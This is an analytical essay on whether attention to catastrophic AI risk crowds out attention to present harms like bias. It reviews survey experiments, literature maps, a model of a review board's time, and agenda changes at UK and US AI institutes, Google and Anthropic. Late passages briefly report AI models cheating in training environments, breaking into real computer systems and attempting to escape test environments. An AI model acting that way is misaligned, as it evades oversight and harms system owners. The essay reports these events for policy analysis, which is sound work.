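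Kasirzadeh goes further and questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate. In the usual picture, which she calls "decisive", one very powerful system causes catastrophe in a single abrupt event. In her "accumulative" alternative, smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices, job losses and violations of rights have left people poorer and less trusting. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information resist efforts to restore order, and governments that can't cooperate drift into war.

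For the benefits agent, this raises the question of whether the tax and health departments use the same model, which neither half of the board had asked. If they do, one fault could stop several services at once, and people the agent had treated unfairly might be less willing to trust the government's instructions during the emergency. Unfair refusals would then weaken everybody's ability to cope with a crisis, as well as harming the claimants.

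Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that spread everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. She answers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects by proposing better monitoring, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing what they find. That is sensible, but one board couldn't do it in 60 hours. She also doesn't say where the critical thresholds are, although she notes that not every social risk has existential implications. Without a threshold, critics of almost any project could claim that it brings collapse a little closer, which wouldn't help the board produce a ranking.

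### What the disagreement is really about

Few research papers in AI ethics or AI safety are openly hostile to the other field, despite the arguments of 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement". Another 32 papers confronted the other field outright, mostly ethics papers criticising safety research, and 59 tried to bring the two fields together.

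The researchers describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but a paper can end up in that category because it is about something else. A paper on the accuracy of face recognition, for example, has no obvious reason to mention superintelligence. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves. Their scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's, then more closely after they read its explanations and changed some of their own scores. The figures are therefore good evidence that most papers stay within one field, but weak evidence of the reasons.

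One real disagreement is over standards of evidence. Stix and Maas suggest that the two groups need different amounts of certainty before they think action is justified, and may read the same evidence differently. For example, the bucket over the system's head could be a small version of a problem that will become dangerous in more capable systems, or a quirk of a simple program that tells us little about them. A board can make progress by asking each member in advance what result would change their mind.

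Another question is how much future people count. If they count as much as we do, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, because it also prevents all the lives that might have followed. Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject this because they think we don't make the world better by improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. This matters less for most boards than it seems, because a board can rank its cases with and without future generations and needs to settle the question only if the order changes. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone who gives priority to the worst-off may choose to work on fairness whatever they believe about extreme risks, so new evidence about AI's abilities might not change that person's ranking.

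People also disagree about how much to trust companies. Müller and Spielkamp worry that the people who shape the story about long-term risk also have money and access. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed a fellow with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access to an important office, but not that the fellow changed Heinrich's mind. People who distrust the companies will want outsiders to choose which risks a safety committee examines, while those who trust them may care more about the committee's technical skill.

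Finally, people disagree about whether one remedy can address both present and catastrophic harms. Often it can. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on explaining how models reach their answers, on auditing, and on whether tests measure what they are meant to. A better test would help reviewers whether they are looking for bias or hacking ability. But some safeguards conflict. The same paper cites research in which methods for reducing toxic language made a model more biased against marginalized groups, and a proof that making a system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone.

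A board can't easily avoid the same problem with open models, which anybody can download and modify. A small clinic might need one because it can't afford a commercial service, or doesn't want to depend on a company that could change its prices or policies. A biosecurity expert might want to keep the same model behind a company's filters, because nobody can withdraw it after release. The board could delay the release or offer the clinic supervised access. If it keeps the model closed, the clinic will continue to depend on the company, and the board should count that dependence as a harm too.

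## Whether attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms

The board that reviewed the housing-benefit agent had 60 hours, so an hour spent trying to break into the payment system was an hour its members couldn't spend finding out whether the agent refused disabled claimants. People usually make a much broader claim, that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern, research, money and reviewers' time away from the harms AI already does. Unlike the moral complaint that this order of priorities is unjust, this claim is about cause and effect, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

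Crowding out means that a rise in attention or resources for one harm causes a fall for another. It might happen in some places and not in others, so it helps to split the claim that it happens into four parts.

| Where crowding out might happen | What would have to fall | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | How seriously people take present harms | Three survey experiments |
| Research effort | Work on present harms | Maps of the literature, which don't test cause |
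| Money and staff | Grants, budgets and jobs for present harms | Scattered figures |
| A board's agenda | Hours and cases devoted to present harms | No direct measurement, apparently |

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in 2024. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

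The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content rather than tone. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. In February, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. The researchers later realised that this question mixed up a harm's likelihood with its impact, so in May they asked about each separately. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

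The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The last column gives the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want this figure below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
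| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, and the February increase was statistically significant. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people in the June study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, and rated the two about equally for impact.

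The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger June study, but a small fall is still possible because the June figures are consistent with a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4. Unlike in June, half of May's participants were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them. If the May result was real, people may have thought that bias was as common as before but mattered less next to extinction. A panel like Stanford's might then give an ordinary case a lower concern score if its members had just discussed a pandemic.

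Some readers consider the matter settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments provide little evidence about how a committee would behave. Participants could rate every harm a ten, because rating one harm highly didn't require rating another lower, but a committee can't give every case 60 hours. The participants also read five headlines once, while a committee may hear about catastrophe for years from colleagues and funders. And by 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more such news.

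*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise takes the experiments as evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophic risk simply distracts individuals from present harms. It says the experiments leave open how such concern affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, a claim that a survey of the public can't confirm or refute.

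### Worry and attention behave differently

Psychologists have studied a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", mostly in connection with climate change. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes it as the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for concern, so an acute threat may crowd out a distant one. Applied to AI, this would predict that discrimination today crowds out worry about a future catastrophe, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. Błaszczyk and Dyczek found mixed results in earlier studies. Concern about the climate seemed to fall during the recession after 2008, but studies of the COVID-19 pandemic disagreed.

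For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. They found no significant change on three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" more than halved, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

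It isn't clear how much of that drop the pandemic caused. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5% of the total, so if they had displaced every other subject equally, climate would have lost only about 1.5% of its share. The pandemic may have displaced climate in particular, or the large climate protests of 2019 may have made the earlier figure unusually high. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco et al., 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. Attention to climate change fell as attention to and worry about COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

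Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, but a board's agenda depends on what its members attend to. They can remain deeply concerned about discrimination and still have no time to discuss it. The climate studies are therefore a reason not to generalise from the AI experiments to boards, though they don't show that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms on boards either.

### Research effort

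Two studies have mapped research on AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 keywords and had a language model discard papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. They classed the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as "pure safety" and the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as "pure ethics". The other 609 matched both lists.

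Their best-known figure is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. They also report 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and these figures show what the total includes. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, they imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

That leaves no room for collaborations involving authors with a mixed record, who seem to have been excluded from the calculation. The figure therefore describes only specialists, but mixed authors make up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, which includes only people with at least two papers. However, one keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as "mixed", and the safety list includes words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation".

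Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of researchers were linked by five or fewer steps of co-authorship. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were linked this closely, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were linked this closely, so ethics research appears to be scattered as well as separate from safety research.

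Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study. They took 1,775 ethics papers from two ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the work of 35 laboratories and researchers. Some of the safety papers hadn't been peer reviewed. They compared the words in titles and abstracts, then sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discussed.

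| Mostly or only in ethics papers | In both | Mostly or only in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Racial disparity and face recognition | Explaining how a system reaches a decision | Catastrophic risk |
| No way to challenge an automated decision | Unreliable tests and benchmarks | AI systems that improve themselves |
| Labour conditions and the environment | Weak governance and malicious use | AI agents that collude with each other |
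| Involving affected people in design | Learning people's values and preferences | Tracing circuits inside a model |

Present harms would get less attention if researchers moved from topics in the left column to topics in the right column. The effect of a move into the middle column would be harder to judge, because that work can serve both fields.

One pattern in the data looks a little like crowding out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified 163 papers that either engaged seriously with the other field or combined the two fields' ideas. Depending on the type of paper, 42% to 50% of these discussed discrimination and related harms, compared with 35% of the other papers. But only 18% to 25% worked on methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of the others. Perhaps people who join the wider debate talk more about discrimination and do less to fix it. But the individual differences could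 be due to chance, and because different people wrote the two sets of papers, nobody knows what they would otherwise have written.

Where researchers work may also affect how much attention they give present harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that work on ethics and bias in generative AI accounts for a far larger share of citations to academic research than of citations to corporate research. Companies also increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be addressed before release, rather than as a statistical problem in how people use the model. Someone who counted papers on biased lending decisions might conclude that companies had lost interest in bias, when some of their work had moved to a different version of the problem. The study doesn't show that concern about catastrophe caused this shift.

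We can't tell from this whether one field takes resources from the other. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together, but that doesn't show that a hospital hired a surgeon instead of a dermatologist. Separation could protect the smaller department if each has its own budget and neither can recruit the other's staff. The nearly equal number of papers in each study also doesn't show that the fields are equally well funded, because it depends partly on which conferences and laboratories the researchers included.

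A better test would follow people over time. If a foundation offered large grants for AI safety in some countries but not in others, researchers could take everyone who had published on fairness before the grants began and check whether those eligible to apply went on to write fewer fairness papers than those who weren't. Roytburg and Miller's records of authors and dates would be a reasonable starting point, though researchers would have to add data on funding.

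### Money and staff

No study appears to directly measure whether spending on catastrophic risk reduces spending on present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left funding out of their analysis, though they describe the divide as partly a struggle over scarce resources. They suggest that money may be one of the main causes of open hostility between the fields, but leave that for others to investigate.

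A few public grants show that funding for work on AI's present harms continued, at least in the short term, after the 2023 warnings about extinction. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million for three years in 2021. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings, it gave DAIR a larger amount per year, $1.1 million for two years. That November, ten American foundations announced over $200 million for work that focused largely on AI's present effects. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of this funding may have been decided before the warnings. The figures also don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction.

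Whether attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms depends on where the resources would otherwise have gone. If a donor is choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics, picking AI safety takes no money from research on biased hiring tools. Similarly, OpenAI might otherwise have trained models with the computing capacity it now uses for extra monitoring. But a company with one vacancy on its responsible AI team may have to choose between a biosecurity specialist and a sociologist, and hiring the biosecurity specialist would leave it less able to work on present harms.

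Companies also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as the downturns that some of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees feared. If a company dismissed its fairness team in the year it hired people to test for hacking, an outsider might blame the new hiring even if the company only wanted to save money. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need several years of budgets and staff numbers by role, both from companies that expanded their safety teams and from comparable ones that didn't. Companies rarely publish such detailed data.

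### Time on a board's agenda

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how a board's use of its time changed after it took on catastrophic risks. NeurIPS has the closest thing to a long-running record in its ethics flags, but it doesn't count catastrophic risks separately. The themes from the first year of Stanford's reviews didn't include these risks, so that year can't be used to study the effects of increased attention to them.

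The share of an agenda given to catastrophic risk doesn't show whether it took attention from present harms. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one with effects on society. The summit was a new event, so nobody had dropped a session on discrimination to make room. The organisers said that other international processes already dealt with such harms, but the programme doesn't show whether those processes got less attention because of the summit.

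A meeting has a fixed number of hours, which is a good reason to expect that time spent on catastrophic risk will leave somewhat less for present harms. But a board may get more hours when its mandate grows, or it may take the time from routine business. Some work, such as checking the benefits agent's log, counts towards both kinds of harm. An extra hour on catastrophic risk could therefore take a full hour, a few minutes or no time away from present harms.

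### A study that would measure the trade-off

A research funder that wants 20 university ethics panels to start considering catastrophic risk could randomly choose ten to get the wider mandate in January and give it to the other ten a year later. Random selection matters because a panel that widens its own mandate has often just had a scare, which may also change the cases it receives.

The researchers would collect agendas and minutes for the year before January and the year after. Ordinary minutes seldom record how long a discussion lasted, so each panel's secretary would have to note when each item began and ended, starting in the first year. Two people would then sort the items into present social harms, catastrophic risks, both, or other business, working separately from copies with the dates and names removed. The average panel's results might look like this, with invented figures:

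| Hours per year | Wider mandate: before | Wider mandate: after | Still waiting: before | Still waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present social harms | 60 | 52 | 60 | 57 |
| Catastrophic risks | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Other business | 35 | 38 | 35 | 37 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 100 | 100 |

Panels with the wider mandate spent eight fewer hours on present harms, but the panels still waiting also lost three hours, for some other reason. The wider mandate therefore cost five hours. It added 24 hours on catastrophic risk, after subtracting the one extra hour among the waiting panels:

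5 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.21

Each extra hour spent on catastrophic risk reduced the time spent on present harms by about 12 minutes. The share of time spent on present harms fell from 60% to 43%, but largely because total time grew, so the share alone, though accurate, exaggerates how much attention present harms lost.

This example leaves out items that concern both kinds of harm. The researchers could count such an item once under each heading or divide its time equally between them, and they should publish both results if the choice changes the answer. They should also use the same calculation to test whether attention to present harms reduces attention to catastrophic ones, on panels that add discrimination or labour to a mandate focused on weapons.

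The main problem is that 20 panels are too few. Panels' hours vary for many reasons, such as a long illness or one very difficult proposal. If the year-to-year change in hours had a standard deviation of 15 across panels, the difference between two groups of ten would have a standard error of about 6.7 hours, and the funder could not distinguish an effect of five hours from zero. To reduce the standard error to 2.5 hours, the funder would need about 72 panels in each group, and few funders could find that many.

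Hours are also a poor measure of the quality of review. A panel might spend less time on discrimination because its members had got better at spotting it, or because a virologist had replaced the lawyer who used to raise it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could send every panel the same invented proposals, each with two hidden flaws. One might describe a medical chatbot whose test data include almost no women and which answers questions about growing dangerous bacteria. Each panel would review several proposals before the mandate changed and several different ones afterwards, in random order. If panels with the wider mandate began to notice the answers about bacteria but stopped noticing the lack of women in the test data, that would be much better evidence of crowding out than a few hours' less discussion of discrimination.

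## What it costs a review body to change its agenda

A panel that replaces its lawyer with a virologist will get worse at reviewing some cases before it gets better at others. The virologist has to learn how the panel works, and the panel loses the lawyer's years of knowledge about which promises researchers tend to break. So even if the panel's new priorities are right, adopting them can leave it worse off, at least for a while.

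### Six costs of changing, and one of staying put

Suppose an ethics board that has mostly examined discrimination in public services decides to spend most of its time on weapons and hacking.

| Cost | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Harms no longer examined | The board sees fewer benefit systems, so one that wrongly refuses disabled claimants starts work untested |
| Lost expertise and case memory | Members leave, and the files record which conditions they set but not why |
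| Retraining | The remaining members spend hours learning about pathogens instead of reviewing projects |
| Delay | Project teams wait while the board writes new criteria |
| Broken relations with affected groups | A claimants' group that helped with earlier tests stops hearing from the board and is less willing to help next time |
| False alarms | Members who don't know what is normal in a field hold up harmless projects |

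Retraining and delays are temporary, though they can last a long time, as with the paused US pathogen studies. Institutional memory and trust take longer to rebuild. For instance, Microsoft's reviewers rely on precedent, but newcomers can't make much use of a past decision if they can't tell why their predecessors made it.

False alarms waste time, and reviewers who see many of them, as the NeurIPS experts did, may start to dismiss real warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people dismissed some warnings from automated monitors as false positives, so flawed training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, stayed in use longer than they should have. It does not explain why people dismissed the warnings.

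Keeping an old agenda also has drawbacks every year, which are easy to overlook because nobody has to propose keeping it or vote for it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them with its existing checks. It froze all changes for roughly a month and flagged over 10% of the environments it was using, for problems that ranged from broken tasks to ones in which a model could cheat. Similarly, a board that wrote its list of harms before AI agents could operate other software might approve projects for years without asking which systems an agent could access.

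### A board with 100 hours

A simple model shows how these costs compare. A board has 100 hours a year and spends x of them on present social harms and the rest on catastrophic risk. Its total benefit, in arbitrary units, is:

√x + 2√(100 − x)

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a harm achieves less than the one before, and the factor of 2 makes work on catastrophic risk achieve twice as much as the same number of hours on social harms.

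| Hours on social harms | Hours on catastrophic risk | Benefit from social-harm work | Benefit from catastrophic-risk work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The split is best when an extra hour would achieve the same amount on either side. An extra hour adds about 1/(2√x) on social harms and 1/√(100 − x) on catastrophic risk. These are equal when 100 − x = 4x, so x = 20.

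A board that moves from the even split to the best one gains about 1.15 units of benefit a year, or 5%. The benefit from social-harm work falls by 2.6 while the benefit from catastrophic-risk work rises by 3.7. People who relied on the board to catch discrimination are therefore worse off, and the gain may go mostly to others.

Now suppose changing the agenda takes 10 hours in the first year. The board has 90 left, which it should divide into 18 and 72, for a total of √18 + 2√72 ≈ 21.2. This is exactly the total it would have achieved by leaving its agenda alone. The board comes out ahead from the second year, unless it changes its agenda again. If the change took 20 hours, the first-year total would be only 20, and the board would still be slightly behind after two years.

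In this model, a committee that spends every hour on catastrophic risk has more reason to change than a board that splits its time evenly, because the first hours on a neglected harm are worth the most. The committee would gain 2.4 units a year by giving 20 hours to social harms, and would break even in the first year even if making the change took 20 hours.

That assumption suits bias testing, where an hour with the right data can expose a glaring fault, but it may not suit a weapons case if reviewers need 60 hours before they learn anything useful. Splitting the hours evenly would then achieve nothing on catastrophic risk, and the total would be 7.1. A board in that position should commit at least 60 hours or leave the case to somebody else.

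The model also assumes the board knows that the weight is 2. If an hour of work on catastrophic risk is really worth the same as an hour on social harms, the even split is best and yields 14.1, while 20 and 80 yields 13.4. The board would then have spent hours on a change that made it less useful. If models become so dangerous that the weight rises to 4, the even split, which was nearly right at a weight of 2, yields 35.4, while the best split yields 41.2. Changing to the best split would then yield more within a year than keeping the even one, even if the change used up 26 hours.

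Other assumptions are harder to fix by changing a number. The model treats a lawyer's hour and a virologist's hour as interchangeable and leaves out work that helps with both kinds of harm. It measures the switching cost only in hours, so it doesn't count a claimants' group's loss of faith in the board. It also adds together benefits to different people, which is a moral choice. The model is still useful for showing that when a board's agenda is already close to the best one, a modest switching cost can wipe out a year's gain from changing it.

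### Britain moves bias to another office

Ethics boards seldom publish enough to show what a change of agenda cost them. Four changes at other kinds of organizations are better documented. Two involved government institutes that test AI models, one was a rewrite of Google's principles, and one moved staff between jobs at Anthropic.

When the UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle's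 department would deal with those through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, meant to ensure that organizations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

Officials presented this as continuity. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) called these the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, though the institute may never have done much work on bias. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

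The grant scheme closed a month after Kyle's letter. According to *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report from his department, DSIT, the scheme had given over £465,000 to four projects, all of which found some bias. One project gave language models nearly identical CVs under different names, and one of the models tended to favour women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job.

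Assurance work continued, but in November 2025 a minister answering a question in Parliament still cited the finished scheme and pointed to existing regulators (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The chair of one of these regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told a parliamentary committee that its budget had been stuck at £17.1 million since 2012, the equivalent of a 35% cut (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). Regulators said they had most of the legal powers they needed to deal with discrimination by AI, but they lacked the money and staff, and much of their enforcement was reactive.

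The AI Security Institute handed over bias but kept some social harms on its agenda, including some threats to personal autonomy. Its research priorities include emotional dependence on AI companions, and in April 2026 it published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Kyle gave no figure for how much bias work the institute had done before, so outsiders can't measure the loss. The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence that the renaming caused it, because the scheme may have been due to end in March anyway.

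### A new name and extra tasks in the United States

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the country's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

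CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess international competition in AI and help resist foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome. These last two tasks would leave it less time to look for harm unless it got more staff.

The department didn't list any work it was abandoning. Officials could use "demonstrable" to exclude a danger that experts take seriously but can't yet test, such as loss of control, which was largely untestable in mid-2025. After the breaches of 2026, they could use the same word to include loss of control.

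Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the change as continuing the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Security testing did continue. Anthropic later thanked the teams at CAISI and its British counterpart for work that it said had materially improved the security of its systems. This is one developer's account, and it doesn't show whether CAISI stopped examining anything else.

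### Google gives up four bans

Google's principles are closer to a review body's mandate, because they tell the company which projects it may take on. Until early 2025 they listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) gives these as weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights. Google wrote the principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

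Google removed the list in February 2025. In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, the company said AI had become a general-purpose technology. It also cited a global competition for AI leadership and said democratic governments and companies should cooperate to support national security. Google said it would now assess whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh" the risks, and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

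The same announcement added a catastrophic risk to Google's safety framework, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google's stated reasons for dropping the bans were about competition and national security, and it didn't say it had dropped them to make room for anything else. The announcement therefore isn't proof that catastrophic risk displaced concern about harms in war and policing.

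A ban also lets a reviewer refuse a weapons contract in minutes, whereas weighing benefits against risks takes hours and requires knowing what the customer will do. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the company had no right to veto lawful military decisions. More than 600 employees had asked Google to refuse all classified work because its staff could not find out how the military used the models.

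The new principles may not have caused this deal. Google called it an extension of an existing agreement, and the company had supplied AI tools to Israel's military under a contract called Project Nimbus while the bans were in force. Google still lost people over its military work. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left that October because of the Pentagon and Nimbus contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company. Two departures don't show a general loss of expertise, but a company that wants employees to report harmful projects needs to keep the ones who do.

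### Anthropic borrows 150 engineers

Anthropic disclosed its reassignment on 31 August 2026, a month after it reported that its models had broken into real computer systems. But the reassignment came earlier, as part of a security effort that began in early April, when the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become worth stealing, and employees were using far more autonomous agents than before.

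According to Anthropic, roughly 150 product engineers temporarily switched to work on security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features, so the time came largely from commercial work. Anthropic did not mention cutting any work on social harms, and the engineers' new work included protecting customers' privacy, a present concern.

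Anthropic reported that fewer people and programs had standing access to customer data or to the files that make up a trained model, and that its computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company reported no measurements of whether these steps reduced harm, and no estimate of what the delayed features cost. It also admitted that the effort, though large and well funded, had missed model evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations, where the incidents it reported in July took place.

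### Ways to keep a mixed agenda

Anthropic decided at the outset when people would return to their old work, a precaution that a review body could easily copy. A board that responds to a hacking scare could state how long its new priorities will last and what would end them. It would have to allow for the time needed to change back, since in the model two moves of 10 hours each would cancel about two years of gains.

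A board could also reserve time for particular harms. If a rule made the board in the model spend at least 30 hours on social harms, its total would fall from 22.4 to 22.2, a loss of less than 1%, because the total changes slowly near the best split. That is a small loss for making sure that a harm stays on the agenda when its main advocate leaves the board. Members might fill the hours with trivial cases when no serious ones arrived, so the board should be able to release unused time late in the year. No AI review body appears to have published a rule like this. The AI Security Institute does something similar by keeping separate research areas for societal resilience and for AI's influence on people, although this doesn't guarantee either area a set number of hours.

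Two linked panels would let each kind of specialist keep learning from their own cases. Stanford has tried this division, with its IRB reviewing risks to research participants and another panel reviewing risks to society, and Microsoft separates sensitive uses from dangerous capabilities. The link between panels usually needs work. One person could sit on both, and each panel could be required to pass on any case it declines. Four British regulators have cooperated through a joint forum since 2020 and set up shared teams. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* still found gaps between the country's laws, with Black and minority ethnic people among those most at risk.

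Another committee of MPs has proposed a different pairing, in which the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence and a new regulator could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the plan, which nobody has tried yet.

Triggers for urgent review let a board respond to surprises without changing its agenda. Developers already use them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's tests for weapons and hacking have warning scores, and Anthropic's software now blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A trigger for discrimination would be easy to write. For example, a board might reopen the housing-benefit case if the agent wrongly refused disabled claimants at twice the rate of other people for two months running. Somebody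 would have to collect the figures, and too low a threshold would produce the false alarms the board was trying to avoid.

Scheduled reviews of scope suit slower changes. US departments must revisit their definition of private information at least every four years, but that interval is too long for AI. The AI Security Institute is less specific and says its list of risks may change as it learns how severe and common new risks are. An annual review seems sensible if the board changes its agenda only when it expects to keep the new one long enough to make the change worthwhile.

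Finally, a board could publish the cases it declined. West Midlands Police publishes papers and minutes about projects its committee has considered, but no AI review body appears to list the ones it turned away. Each entry could be one line giving the type of system, the possible harm, the reason for declining and who else might examine it. Companies would object to revealing unreleased products, and details of a weapons risk could help an attacker, so some boards might have to publish only yearly totals by category. Naming another examiner matters because readers can then check on it. In the British letter, Kyle named the scheme that would deal with bias, so anyone could look it up and discover that it had closed the following month.
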